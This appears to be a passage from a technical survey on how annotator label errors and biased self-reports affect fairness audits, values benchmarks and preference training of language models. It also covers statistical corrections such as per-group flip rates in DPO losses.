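A perfect filter flags kinds 3 and 4. It catches all 50 of the posts labelled harmful in group A but only 200 of the 340 in group B, or 59 percent, so it looks unfair to B and the rule forbids it. The rule allows a filter that flags kinds 1 and 3, because it catches half of the posts labelled harmful in each group. Accuracy for group A then falls from 100 to 50 percent, although A's labels contain no mistakes.

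Wang, Liu and Levy call this the best filter that meets the requirement. But flagging every post also meets it and contradicts fewer labels (110 instead of 250), though A's accuracy is still 50 percent. With these numbers, ordinary training on the pooled labels would produce a filter that flags everything even without the fairness rule, because B has four times as many posts. The rule's own effect is clearer if A also has 100 posts of each kind. Ordinary training then produces the perfect filter, and the fairness rule replaces it with one that is right half the time for both groups.

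The general reason is that the posts labelled harmful are a mixture. If q is the share of them that really are harmful, then

recorded true positive rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

This assumes that, within each group, mistakes are random among truly harmful posts and among truly harmless posts. For group A, q is 1. For group B, it is 200/340, or 0.59. If the groups are otherwise alike and the filter can't see who wrote a post, their recorded rates match only when the filter's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Such a filter is useless because it flags harmful and harmless posts at the same rate.

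In an experiment on census data, Wang, Liu and Levy flipped 30 percent of women's income labels and left men's unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates for the two groups reduced accuracy from 80 to 73 percent for men and from 92 to 88 percent for women.

### Which fairness measures survive which errors

The mixture formula also shows when label errors do not distort a fairness measure. If annotators overlook some harmful posts but never flag harmless ones, every post labelled harmful is harmful, so q is 1 and the recorded true positive rate is correct. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves the equivalent result for decisions such as loans, where a past decision-maker wrongly marked some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified.

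| Random mistakes in one group's labels | Equal share flagged | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Both rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts labelled harmless | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Harmless posts labelled harmful | Survives | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Both | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A measure "survives" if a filter that treats groups equally on the recorded labels would also treat them equally on the correct labels. A measure that survives may still be a poor goal. Flagging an equal share of each group's posts survives in every row because it doesn't depend on the labels, but Bakalar and colleagues reject it for moderation because one group may in fact post more harassment.

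Annotators who misread a dialect mostly label harmless posts as harmful, so false positive rates are the safer comparison, which supports the way Sap and colleagues compared dialects. Their false positive rate of 46.3 percent may be too low, because annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be random. The calculation excludes harmless tweets that annotators wrongly called offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels is especially likely to flag such tweets.

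### Audits that share the fault

An auditor who measures fairness with the faulty labels can find equality that doesn't exist. In another example from Wang, Liu and Levy, group A's labels are clean and a quarter of group B's are flipped. A classifier has a recorded true positive rate of 50 percent in both groups, but its actual rate is 50 percent in A and 67 percent in B. The mixture formula accounts for the difference: in B, q is 0.75 and the false positive rate is zero, so the recorded rate is 0.75 × 67, or 50 percent. (The paper's own conversion formula gives 42 percent for B, which contradicts its example. It wrongly assumes that, once the recorded label is known, the truth has no further connection with the classifier's output.)

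Label errors affect small groups more, even when error rates are equal across groups. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped test labels at random and remeasured calibration error. On every task, it changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income task, flipping 10 percent of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20 percent. Training methods designed to tolerate label errors protected the larger group better.

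When the true labels are unavailable, sensitivity analysis shows how wrong a conclusion could be. Fogliato and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They asked what would follow if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Among white defendants, the recorded false positive rate was 23 percent and the recorded miss rate was 48 percent. For illustration, suppose police rearrested 400 of 1,000 white defendants. At those rates, COMPAS would have rated 208 of the 400 and 138 of the other 600 as high risk. Suppose also that 120 of the 600 had reoffended.

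- If COMPAS had rated all 120 as high risk, the true false positive rate would be 18/480, or 4 percent, and the miss rate 192/520, or 37 percent.
- If it had rated none of them as high risk, the false positive rate would be 138/480, or 29 percent, and the miss rate 312/520, or 60 percent.

The truth must lie between these extremes, whatever caused the missed arrests. Fogliato and colleagues chose the number of hidden reoffenders so that reoffending would be equally common among Black and white defendants. Most ways of dividing those reoffenders between high and low risk made the racial gaps larger than the recorded ones, and no division closed the gaps in both error rates. Their main analysis assumes that there were no false arrests and that Black defendants' records are accurate. They admit that this is implausible and also provide a version without the second assumption.

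An auditor of dialect labels can calculate what share of the "harmful" labels on dialect posts would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If the share is only 2 percent, the conclusion deserves little confidence.

### Relabelling, matched pairs and signal detection

The most direct check is to have speakers of the dialect relabel a random sample of posts, including ones the original annotators did not flag. A sample of only flagged posts would reveal false alarms but not misses. The speakers should also label some mainstream posts, without seeing the original labels, to check whether they are more lenient about everything.

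Matched pairs change only the dialect of a text, though keeping the meaning fixed is difficult. The auditor shows each version to a different random half of the annotators, or gives both to a model, and compares the results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translated 17,479 real tweets into mainstream English and then back again. Across six language models, the sentiment label differed between the original and the mainstream version in 15 to 53 percent of pairs. Bad translation explains little of the 15 percent result, because that model's rate was still 13 percent among tweets that kept their label after the round trip and whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers. Yang's typing noise is another useful control because it shows whether a model reacts to the dialect or to any unusual spelling.

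A difference within matched pairs shows that dialect affects the label, but not which label is right. For that, the auditor again needs a reference, such as the speakers' labels. Signal detection analysis can then show what kind of mistake the annotators are making. Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, describe a labeller as forming an impression of how bad a post is and flagging it if the impression passes a threshold. Impressions of harmless and harmful posts follow two bell curves of equal width. The separation d′ is the distance between their centres, and the threshold t is measured from the centre of the harmless curve:

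t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. The threshold is easier to interpret as the chance that a post exactly on the borderline is harmful. If φ is the share of all posts that are harmful, that chance is

1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−t·d′ + d′²/2))

Here are some invented figures, with a fifth of all posts harmful:

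| Posts | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Separation d′ | Chance of harm at the borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 10% | 20% | 2.12 | 29% |
| Dialect, if labellers are stricter | 30% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 7% |
| Dialect, if labellers can't read it well | 16% | 42% | 1.20 | 29% |

Labellers who are stricter with dialect can tell harmful posts from harmless ones as well as they can in mainstream English, but they flag dialect posts on much weaker suspicion. Clearer instructions may fix that. Labellers who can't read the dialect well need to learn it better, or the developer needs to find others. The results of Zhou and colleagues look mostly like a shifted threshold, since the models still ranked most pairs correctly in every language.

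Bakalar and colleagues prefer this analysis to raw error rates because easy posts distort those rates. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate, no matter how labellers treat its borderline posts. Easy posts still distort the analysis somewhat, because its formula for t uses the same false positive rate. Running it on matched pairs helps, because both versions then contain the same mix of easy and hard posts.

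### Whose reading counts

All these checks depend on someone judging what a post means, and speakers of a dialect don't always agree. In the study of 17,479 tweets, three native speakers checked 2,000 translations. All three agreed about 91 percent of the translations when judging whether the meaning was preserved, but about only 80 percent when judging whether the back-translation sounded natural. They came from the West Coast, the Northeast and the Mid-Atlantic, so Southern speakers might have disagreed with them more.

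For questions of meaning, reference labels should come from people who can show that they understand the dialect, for example by explaining test sentences correctly. Race is a poor substitute for such a test, because many African Americans don't use the dialect in every setting, or at all. A general panel's labels may also reflect racial prejudice. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. But screening the panel by belief would let the developer determine the labels for contested posts through the choice of raters.

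Speakers of African American English want different things from a chatbot, so no panel can decide for all of them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites studies in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses African American English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. A reward model that always favours mainstream answers is therefore wrong for some speakers, and one that always favoured answers in the user's dialect would be too.

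When dialect speakers disagree about what a post means or whether it is harmful, the auditor can repeat the analysis, treating each speaker's labels as correct in turn. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless mainstream posts. If it wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless dialect posts by the strictest speaker's labels and 40 percent by the most lenient speaker's, it flags harmless dialect posts more often whichever speaker is right. If those rates are instead 8 and 40 percent, the auditor should report that the finding depends on whose labels are correct.

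## Self-reported values and demographics

Errors in what people report about themselves are harder to catch than errors in labels. Speakers of a dialect can relabel a tweet written in it, but no outsider can do the same for a respondent's religiousness or her true preference between two parties. Alignment relies on such self-reports at several points.

Values surveys are used both to train models and to score them. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 411,174 records from four American, European and Chinese surveys. They marked the recorded answers to their own questionnaire as correct. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) scores GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models by how closely they match national answers to 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Developers also ask people what they want from an AI, such as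 accuracy or caution. Annotators' answers about their age, sex, ethnicity or politics determine which group they are counted in, so every weight and every comparison between groups depends on those answers.

### Church attendance, collectivism and support for the government

People overstate behaviour that their community admires, and communities admire different things. Church attendance can be checked against time diaries, in which people list what they did on a given day without being asked about church. In a broadcast about the sociologist Philip Brenner's research, WHQR (2012), an American public radio station, reported that 45 percent of Irish people say they attend weekly and that diaries also show 45 percent. Among Americans, 35 to 45 percent say they attend weekly, but diaries show about 25 percent. The two countries therefore look similarly observant in surveys but are about 20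 points apart in diaries.

Overstatement of church attendance also varies by religious group within the United States. In a survey reported in Christianity Today's *Which Americans Exaggerate Church Attendance Most* (2014), 9 percent of white evangelicals told a telephone interviewer that they rarely went to church, compared with 17 percent online. The difference was 10 points for Black Protestants and 17 or 18 for Catholics and white mainline Protestants. Some of these differences could reflect who answers online.

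Survey comparisons of demographic groups within a country may be sound even when comparisons between countries are not. *Investigating the Effect of Bias in Survey Measures of Church Attendance* compares surveys with diaries across 14 countries and four decades, and finds that the links between demographic traits and attendance do not differ significantly or consistently between the two.

Most self-reported values can't be checked against a record such as a diary. Someone asked whether she is traditional has to compare herself with other people, usually those around her. A woman who prays once a week may call herself devout in a secular city and lax in a village where everyone prays daily. In 2002 Steven Heine and colleagues showed how this reference-group effect can hide a cultural difference. Experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but people's ratings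 of themselves did not show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with.

Political self-descriptions have a related problem, because the words mean different things in different places. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) puts 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales. In the United States, people who place themselves further right tend to be more socially conservative, with a correlation of 0.51. In Slovakia, where people still associate "left" with the communist government, the correlation is −0.20. Yet *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), which compares models with the World Values Survey, classes anyone who chose 1 to 3 on the ten-point left–right scale as liberal. In a country like Slovakia, that rule would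 tend to put social conservatives in the liberal group.

People may also give a safe answer when an honest one is risky. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) asked people in China about their support for the government, both directly and through list experiments, which hide each person's answer. Reported support was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. Wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents concealed the most, so the error varied by group within the country too. The 25-point gap is unusually large. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) pooled 30 years of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that the bias is usually below 10 points and sometimes close to zero.

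### Whether values scales are comparable

Researchers usually combine several questions into a scale, and comparing groups' averages on it requires measurement invariance up to the level of equal thresholds. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, tested a widely used American scale that measures authoritarianism without mentioning politics. Each question asks which of two qualities matters more in a child, such as independence or respect for elders. Another pairs self-reliance with obedience. Black Americans score higher on the scale than White Americans, although they favour more egalitarian policies. One suggested explanation is that "respect for elders" means family courtesy in some communities and deference to authority in others.

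In four national surveys from 2008 and 2016, the questions were related to the underlying trait about equally strongly in both groups, but the groups differed in their thresholds, the level of the trait at which respondents chose the "authoritarian" answer. Black respondents had lower thresholds in most of the surveys, but in one 2008 survey they had higher thresholds on three of the four questions. Zheng concludes that adjusting for the thresholds shrinks the racial gap without eliminating it, although the same 2008 survey is again an exception.

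The size of the adjusted gap is doubtful. To put both groups on one scale, Zheng used anchor questions that should work identically for everyone, such as whether respondents enjoy complex thinking or how they feel about Jewish and Asian people. In three of the four surveys, the anchors failed the test for equal thresholds. Zheng also chose anchors that have little to do with authoritarianism, so they provide little information about how authoritarian each group is.

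The World Values Survey has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its index of emancipative values combines 12 questions about autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and having a say, and political scientists use it to explain why some countries become democratic. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) found that the questions do not form the same pattern across ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one question was barely related to the value it was meant to measure, or was related in the wrong direction. Only the part of the index about divorce, abortion and homosexuality was comparable across countries, and only under a test that tolerates small differences.

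Survey questions that fail the standard test can still be useful. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* examines two sets of questions in 60 countries. The questions about liberal democracy failed the test, but a newer method called alignment, which also allows for small differences, produced usable national averages.

Some of the index's defenders think the tests are at fault. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that scales with fixed endpoints produce test failures for arithmetical reasons. If 98 percent of a country's respondents say that homosexuality is never acceptable, their answers vary so little that they can correlate only weakly with answers about divorce, even if everyone understands both questions. They add that the index still relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023),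 in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that models for ordered categories can handle answers bunched at the end of a scale, and that a correlation with outside variables is evidence only if the scale is already comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, defend the arithmetical argument and offer a proof.

The critics have a point about what a failed test proves, but an auditor still needs a positive reason to trust a difference between averages. Such differences are harder to trust in AI benchmarks than in the index, because most benchmarks score one question at a time, which makes these tests impossible.

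Comparing surveys of the same country gives a rough idea of the possible error. Ibrahim and colleagues found that different survey programmes place the same national population up to 0.7 standard deviations apart, while consecutive rounds of a single programme differ by only 0.05 to 0.11. Switching surveys can therefore shift a country's measured position much more than several years of real change would.

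### Matching a model to national averages

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) present a benchmark that treats survey answers as the target. They asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 personas, each defined by country, sex, age group and education, and compared the answers with those of real people of the same description. They measured the difference with the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a share of the greatest possible distance. The largest distance for any model and country was 0.436, for a Chinese model answering as Chinese people.

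They next tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on its five worst personas, all elderly Americans, and its misfit fell by 16.8 percent. But after tuning, the five worst personas were all elderly Chinese.

The score counts every departure from the recorded answers as the model's mistake. Suppose 90 percent of a group tell an interviewer that they support the government but only 65 percent really do, a gap like the one in the Chinese list experiments. On this yes/no question, a model that says yes 65 percent of the time has a misfit of 0.25, while a model that says yes 90 percent of the time has a misfit of zero. Tuning would then teach the model what people say when they feel watched. Errors like this could account for part of the 0.436, but the score alone cannot show how much. Survey error also affects which personas look worst, and therefore which ones a developer fixes.

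Survey results used to score models can be precise and still biased. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) splits the European Social Survey's respondents into two random halves and finds a median correlation of 0.98 between the country differences in each half. Both halves answered the same translation under the same social pressures, so the correlation would be just as high if respondents throughout a country overstated their tolerance. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which scores models on the same survey, cites evidence that the survey's short values questionnaire relates to the underlying values equally strongly across countries. That evidence supports comparing relationships between values across countries, but not comparing national averages.

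National averages also leave out most political disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that 58 to 88 percent of the variation in political attitudes, depending on the subject, lies within countries. Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average on social issues, so a model tuned to the average would treat the two publics alike, even though the spread of opinion is more than two and a half times as wide in Israel.

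Williams and colleagues therefore checked whether models also reproduce the correlations between answers to different questions. A model fine-tuned on different groups' online posts matched the distribution of answers better than one told to play a persona, but it did slightly worse on the correlations, and neither model reproduced them closely. Error that varies by group can still distort this check, because the researchers calculated each correlation from the averages of ten groups. If one group overstates both its piety and its patriotism, the two will appear more closely linked than they are.

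Ranking models against each other is more reliable than placing a model among countries. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two legitimate courses of action. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale when the researchers changed details such as the topic or the model's assigned role, but the order of the models stayed much the same. A developer who needs a model to match a particular country could compare it with that country's results from two survey programmes, and treat any mismatch smaller than the difference between the two results as inconclusive.

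### What people say they want and what they reward

Stated priorities can be checked in a different way, by comparing them with the same people's ratings of answers. Participants in the PRISM dataset said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them before they talked to any models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants gave to 29,347 answers.

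The length of an answer, which the survey had not asked about, was the strongest predictor of its rating. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length went with 5.6 more points out of 100. Whether people's stated priorities predicted their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. People who cared more about a quality gave the matching feature only 0.09 points more weight, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. People who cared more about a quality favoured models that others had found strong on it, by 0.93 points. This effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

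One possible explanation for the gap is that people misreport their priorities. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and factual accuracy at 89, but reflecting their own values at 54. People might give the high ratings because they sound respectable or because they sincerely hold those priorities. The link with other people's opinions shows that the stated priorities contain real information, though they may also be partly misreported.

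Another possible explanation is the limited rating data. Participants had a median of six conversations, too few to estimate how much each person rewards length. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weight of every feature twice, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. In their simulations, even stable differences between people produced a correlation nearly as low, 0.044 for length. By the standard formula, 0.044 implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a person's full set of conversations. Even a perfectly honest and accurate report would then correlate with the estimated weight at no more than about 0.29, so a weak correlation for individuals is poor evidence of dishonesty.

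The third possibility is that priorities and ratings measure different things, both worth knowing. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, so they can report a concrete preference when they have one in mind. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone can sincerely want accuracy and still rate longer answers higher.

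This last reading fits the evidence best, but it doesn't make the ratings a safe target. If an answer seems more accurate only because it is long, the annotator would probably retract her rating once she realized this, so the rating is an error under individual truth. A developer can test this by showing annotators a long and a short answer with the same facts and asking which they would rather receive.

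The study gives little support for using demographics to fill the gap. Adding demographic traits and experience with AI to a model that predicted people's choices lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, while switching to a better model without any personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points. The match between people's priorities and their ratings did not detectably vary with their familiarity with language models. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison by age and nationality to learn whether the match varies with either.

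### Misreported demographics

Annotators can also end up in the wrong group if they misclick, share an account, have two ethnicities but can select only one, or falsely claim a trait that qualifies them for more work.

Suppose that 65 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B prefer a cautious answer, and that the groups are the same size. If 10 percent of each group tick the other's box, the people recorded as A are nine-tenths A and one-tenth B:

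recorded A = 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 35 = 62 percent

recorded B = 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 65 = 38 percent

The true gap of 30 points appears as 24. If a share m of each of two equal-sized groups is recorded in the other group, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2m. These recording errors also make an audit understate differences in error between groups. If B's true flip rate is 20 percent and A's is 5 percent, the recorded rates will be 18.5 and 6.5 percent.

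Misreported group membership distorts results much more for small groups. Suppose group B is 5 percent of the pool and group A is the rest. If everyone in B reports their group correctly but 2 percent of A's members tick B's box, those members are 1.9 percent of the pool and more than a quarter of the people recorded as B. A true 30-point gap between the groups then appears as about 22 points.

These calculations assume that people recorded in the wrong group answer like the rest of their real group. The insincere respondents in Pew's survey probably did not, and such misreporting can make groups that agree appear to differ.

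### Asking more privately, and asking again

The church figures suggest that people answer more honestly without an interviewer, and removing the interviewer is the cheapest way to get more honest answers. Most annotators already work alone at a screen, so this would help less with them than with telephone respondents. They may still worry that the platform, an employer or a government could connect their answers to their names. Collecting sensitive answers anonymously would help, but then the developer couldn't link those answers to the labels.

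Indirect questions hide the individual's answer. In a list experiment, half of the respondents might see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement.

List experiments are less precise than direct questions. With 1,000 respondents and a typical standard deviation of one statement in the counts, the standard error is about 6 points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question. The direct question therefore gives the smaller expected error unless its bias exceeds roughly 6 points, and Blair and colleagues' results suggest that its bias is often smaller than that. When a list experiment compares two groups of 500, the standard error of the difference rises to about 13 points.

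Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance instead. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die, says yes on a one, says no on a six and answers truthfully otherwise. If p is the true share of yes answers, then

recorded share = 1/6 + (4/6)p

If 40 percent of recorded answers are yes, the estimated true share is p = (0.40 − 0.167)/0.667, or 35 percent. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but the developer needs about 2.4 times as many people to match the precision of a direct question. The method also relies on people trusting the die. If a tenth of one group ignore it and always say no, that group's recorded share falls to 36 percent and its estimate to 29 percent, so the method would introduce a new error that varies by group. Both indirect methods estimate a group's bias without revealing who misreported, so they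 cannot correct individual training records.

Replacing human respondents with AI models does not remove social desirability bias. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), all three models tested gave the socially desirable answer more often than respondents in a 2020 American election survey did. GPT-4.1-mini gave it more often by an average of about 19 percentage points across nine questions.

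For demographics, the developer can ask the same questions again some months later and compare the answers. If people tick the wrong one of two boxes 10 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, their two answers will disagree 18 percent of the time. The developer can calculate the error rate from that figure, then divide the recorded gap of 24 points by 0.8 to get the true gap of 30 points. The check requires storing personal data that can be linked over time, which may make people less candid. The developer also has to allow for traits that change, such as age, income or religion, and the check will miss people who deliberately give the same false answer both times.

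## Estimating group error rates and correcting the training data

A developer who knows a group's flip rate can remove the effect of random flips from the training data without collecting new labels. Estimating the rate is hard because every method relies on assumptions that may hold for one group and fail for another.

### Three ways to estimate a flip rate

The cheapest way is to show annotators some comparisons twice. Two answers agree if both are correct or both are flipped. If flips are independent, then

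agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

A group that gives the same answer on 68 percent of repeats has an estimated flip rate of 0.20, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for 1,000 repeats and 2.7 points for 200.

The estimate is too low if annotators remember what they chose. If they copy their first answer on 30 percent of repeats, agreement rises to 78 percent and the estimate falls to 0.13. The estimate is also too low if members of the group differ in how often they flip. If half never flip and half flip 40 percent of the time, agreement is 76 percent, which gives an estimate of 0.14 when the true average is 0.20.

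Repeating comparisons also fails to detect consistent misreading, because people give the same wrong answer each time. If a group misreads 15 percent of comparisons in this way and makes no other mistakes, its estimated flip rate is zero.

An auditor can detect consistent misreading with a validation subsample, which is a random sample of each group's labels measured again by a better method. If the target is individual truth, the same annotators might compare the answers again with more time and an explanation of any difficult terms. If the target is a written rule, trained experts might apply it. If 60 of 300 labels are reversed, the estimated flip rate is 0.20, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The auditor can also check whether the errors favor one kind of answer.

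This method assumes that the second measurement is accurate, and equally accurate for every group. If the experts make independent mistakes 5 percent of the time, they will disagree with 23 percent of the labels from a group whose true flip rate is 20 percent. If the experts share the group's misreading, they will not detect the errors it causes.

A latent-class model treats the correct answers as unknown and infers them from the pattern of agreement between annotators. It needs no repeats and no better method, but it does need at least three annotators with comparisons in common. For any two annotators with independent errors,

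2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 74 percent of comparisons and with Carla on 66 percent, while Ben and Carla agree on 62 percent. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each result is the product of two people's values of 1 − 2e, where e is a person's flip rate. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of her 1 − 2e, so her flip rate is 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.20 for Ben and 0.30 for Carla. This assumes that each comparison has one correct answer for everybody and that all three people do better than chance.

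### Undoing the flips in a recorded rate

Flips change a true preference rate p into a recorded rate of e + p(1 − 2e). Solving for p gives

p = (recorded rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier two-group example, group B's recorded rate for response X was 0.62 and its flip rate was 0.20. The formula returns 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, which is the true rate.

The correction also divides the standard error by 0.6, which makes the estimate less precise. With 400 votes from group B, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.0 points.

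The greater risk is using the wrong flip rate. If the developer assumes 0.30, the formula gives 0.80, which is ten points too high. The uncorrected rate was only eight points too low.

If the formula gives an impossible result, the assumed flip rate may not hold for every comparison. A group with a flip rate of 0.20 on every comparison cannot be recorded as choosing one answer more than 80 percent of the time. If group B's recorded rate is 90 percent, the formula gives a true rate of 117 percent. The group probably makes fewer mistakes on easy comparisons, so the developer needs separate flip rates for easy and hard ones.

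Errors that lean towards one response need two rates. If f is the chance that someone who prefers Y records X, and m is the chance of the opposite mistake, then

p = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that label flips that are more common for one recorded label than the other can be reduced to symmetric flips. This helps when the error depends on which response came first, but not when annotators overstate their liking for polite answers, since they will do that whether the polite answer comes first or second.

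### A training loss with a flip rate for each group

Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so the correction has to go into the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Write ℓ(X) for the ordinary loss when the label says X won, and ℓ(Y) for the loss when it says Y won. The developer wants corrected losses L(X) and L(Y) that equal the ordinary loss on the annotator's true choice, once averaged over the flips. For annotators who prefer X and annotators who prefer Y, respectively, this requires

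(1 − e)L(X) + eL(Y) = ℓ(X)

eL(X) + (1 − e)L(Y) = ℓ(Y)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, gives

L(X) = ((1 − e)ℓ(X) − eℓ(Y)) / (1 − 2e)

and L(Y) is the same with X and Y exchanged. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived this loss for preference data with a single flip rate. Wang, Liu and Levy use a version for classification in which each group has its own rates. Combining the two is simple: when a member of group g supplies the label, the developer uses that group's rate for e.

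With a flip rate of 0.20, each recorded choice counts as 4/3 of a vote for the chosen answer and minus 1/3 of a vote for the other. Group B's 62 percent then becomes 4/3 × 62 − 1/3 × 38, or 70 percent. The loss is unbiased because the two equations hold for each annotator, regardless of what other annotators prefer.

Another common correction leaves the loss alone and changes the model's prediction. If P is the predicted probability of the true choice, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is (1 − e)P + e(1 − P), and the developer fits this to the labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this likelihood correction. The two corrections give very different results when groups disagree, as in the two-group example, where the true pooled rate for X is 0.520.

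| Treatment of the labels | Pooled rate for X | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.488 | Y |
| Unbiased loss, with the average flip rate (0.08) for everyone | 0.486 | Y |
| Likelihood correction, with each group's own rate | 0.458 | Y |
| Unbiased loss, with each group's own rate | 0.520 | X |
| Unbiased loss, with B's rate overestimated at 0.30 | 0.560 | X |

A single error rate for everyone can't fix the ranking, because it only enlarges the existing margin. The likelihood correction makes the ranking worse even though it uses the right rates. It assumes that both groups report on one shared preference, so it counts B's noisier labels as weaker evidence and multiplies B's weight by roughly (1 − 2e)², or 0.36. If the groups did share a preference, this would be the more precise method. When the target is individuals' true preferences and the groups may differ, the developer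 should use the unbiased loss.

Because the unbiased loss subtracts a term, a flexible model can keep lowering it by raising the probability it assigns to a single recorded label, so the developer has to stop training early or otherwise limit that probability. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simple class of models, that the estimation error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). They assume the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

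### What noise-robust preference methods achieve

*PORT* (2026) sorts the noise-robust versions of direct preference optimization (DPO) into three families. Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain, filtering discards suspicious comparisons, and reweighting reduces their influence.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested several methods on a small language model. They flipped 10, 20 or 30 percent of 19,852 labels at random, then used a public reward model to compare the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50 percent means the two models did equally well.

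| Method | Win rate, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, given the true flip rate | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Unbiased loss, given the true flip rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 removes its effect, and 0 reverses it. The weight falls when the partly trained model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO also handles each label separately, mixing the losses for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie.

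Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data without added flips, with win rates of 52.8 and 53.8 percent, so undoing the added flips can't explain their whole advantage. RW-DPO also doesn't identify flips well. It flagged about 30 percent of the flipped labels and 11 to 13 percent of the others. Luo and colleagues prove that if people split 70 to 30 on a comparison and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a detector that knew the true scores would be wrong 30 percent of the time about whether a single label was flipped.

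None of the eight robust methods in Luo and colleagues' overview sets a separate flip rate for each annotator group, and their experiment used the same rate throughout. Xu and colleagues come closer, arguing that a fixed flip rate is unrealistic and predicting each comparison's rate from the length of the answers, how improbable the text is under the model, and the gap between the scores. A developer could add the annotator's group as an input, but the likelihood correction would then reduce the noisier group's influence, as in the table above.

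Methods that treat a label as suspect when it contradicts the model can also harm minorities. RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which already leans towards the majority, so a sincere minority choice can be indistinguishable from a flipped label.

### Dawid–Skene models and dissenting minorities

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known latent-class model in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against those answers. It then infers the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

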